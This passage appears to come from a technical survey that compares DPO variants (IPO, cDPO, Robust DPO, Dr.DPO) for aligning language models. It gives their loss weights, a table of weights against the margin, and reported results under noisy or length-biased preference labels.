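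Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, (G - 1/(2τ))², where τ sets a target for the gap. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains this change by saying that DPO may be under-regularised and may converge to a model that always gives the same answer. The first update has the same direction as in DPO, but an example's weight turns negative once its gap exceeds the target.

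Xu and colleagues found that the gap stayed near 5 on six further models under IPO with a target of 5, while under DPO it reached 204 to 629. By analogy with the squared error in the four-point dataset, IPO should also unlearn a spurious feature faster, but they did not test this. Despite its fixed target, IPO has not been the better method overall. In the comparison by Qu and colleagues, its length-adjusted win rate on Llama3-8B was 8.6 per cent, against 19.2 per cent for DPO.

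Two variants of DPO use an estimate ε of the fraction of wrong labels. Conservative DPO (cDPO) treats each label as correct with probability 1 - ε, which gives the weight sigmoid(-m) - ε. Robust DPO, from *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), corrects the loss so that its average over random label flips equals the loss on clean labels. Its weight is sigmoid(-m) + ε/(1-2ε). The table compares the weights for ε = 0.1.

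| Margin m | DPO | FocalPO (γ = 0.05) | cDPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -4 | 0.982 | 0.642 | 0.882 | 1.107 |
| -2 | 0.881 | 0.708 | 0.781 | 1.006 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.466 | 0.4 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.118 | 0.019 | 0.244 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | -0.082 | 0.143 |

The two corrections shift the weight in opposite directions. cDPO stops pushing at a margin of 2.2, which limits how far the model can fit a wrong label. Robust DPO makes up for the pushes that flipped pairs cancel, but its weight never falls below 0.125, so in a long run it has the same risk as a constant weight. In the tests in *Provably Robust DPO*, robust DPO had significantly higher win rates than both DPO and cDPO. On ordinary preference data, Xu and colleagues found cDPO about one point worse than DPO at following instructions.

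Both corrections assume random errors, and neither changes the direction of the first update. Errors that depend on length are harder to handle because they change the average difference. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested this by flipping labels to favour shorter answers. Dr.DPO, another noise-robust variant, did worse than plain DPO when 20 per cent or more of the labels were flipped. The paper's own method, which gives less weight to pairs whose margins are easily upset by a small change to the model, lost accuracy more gradually.
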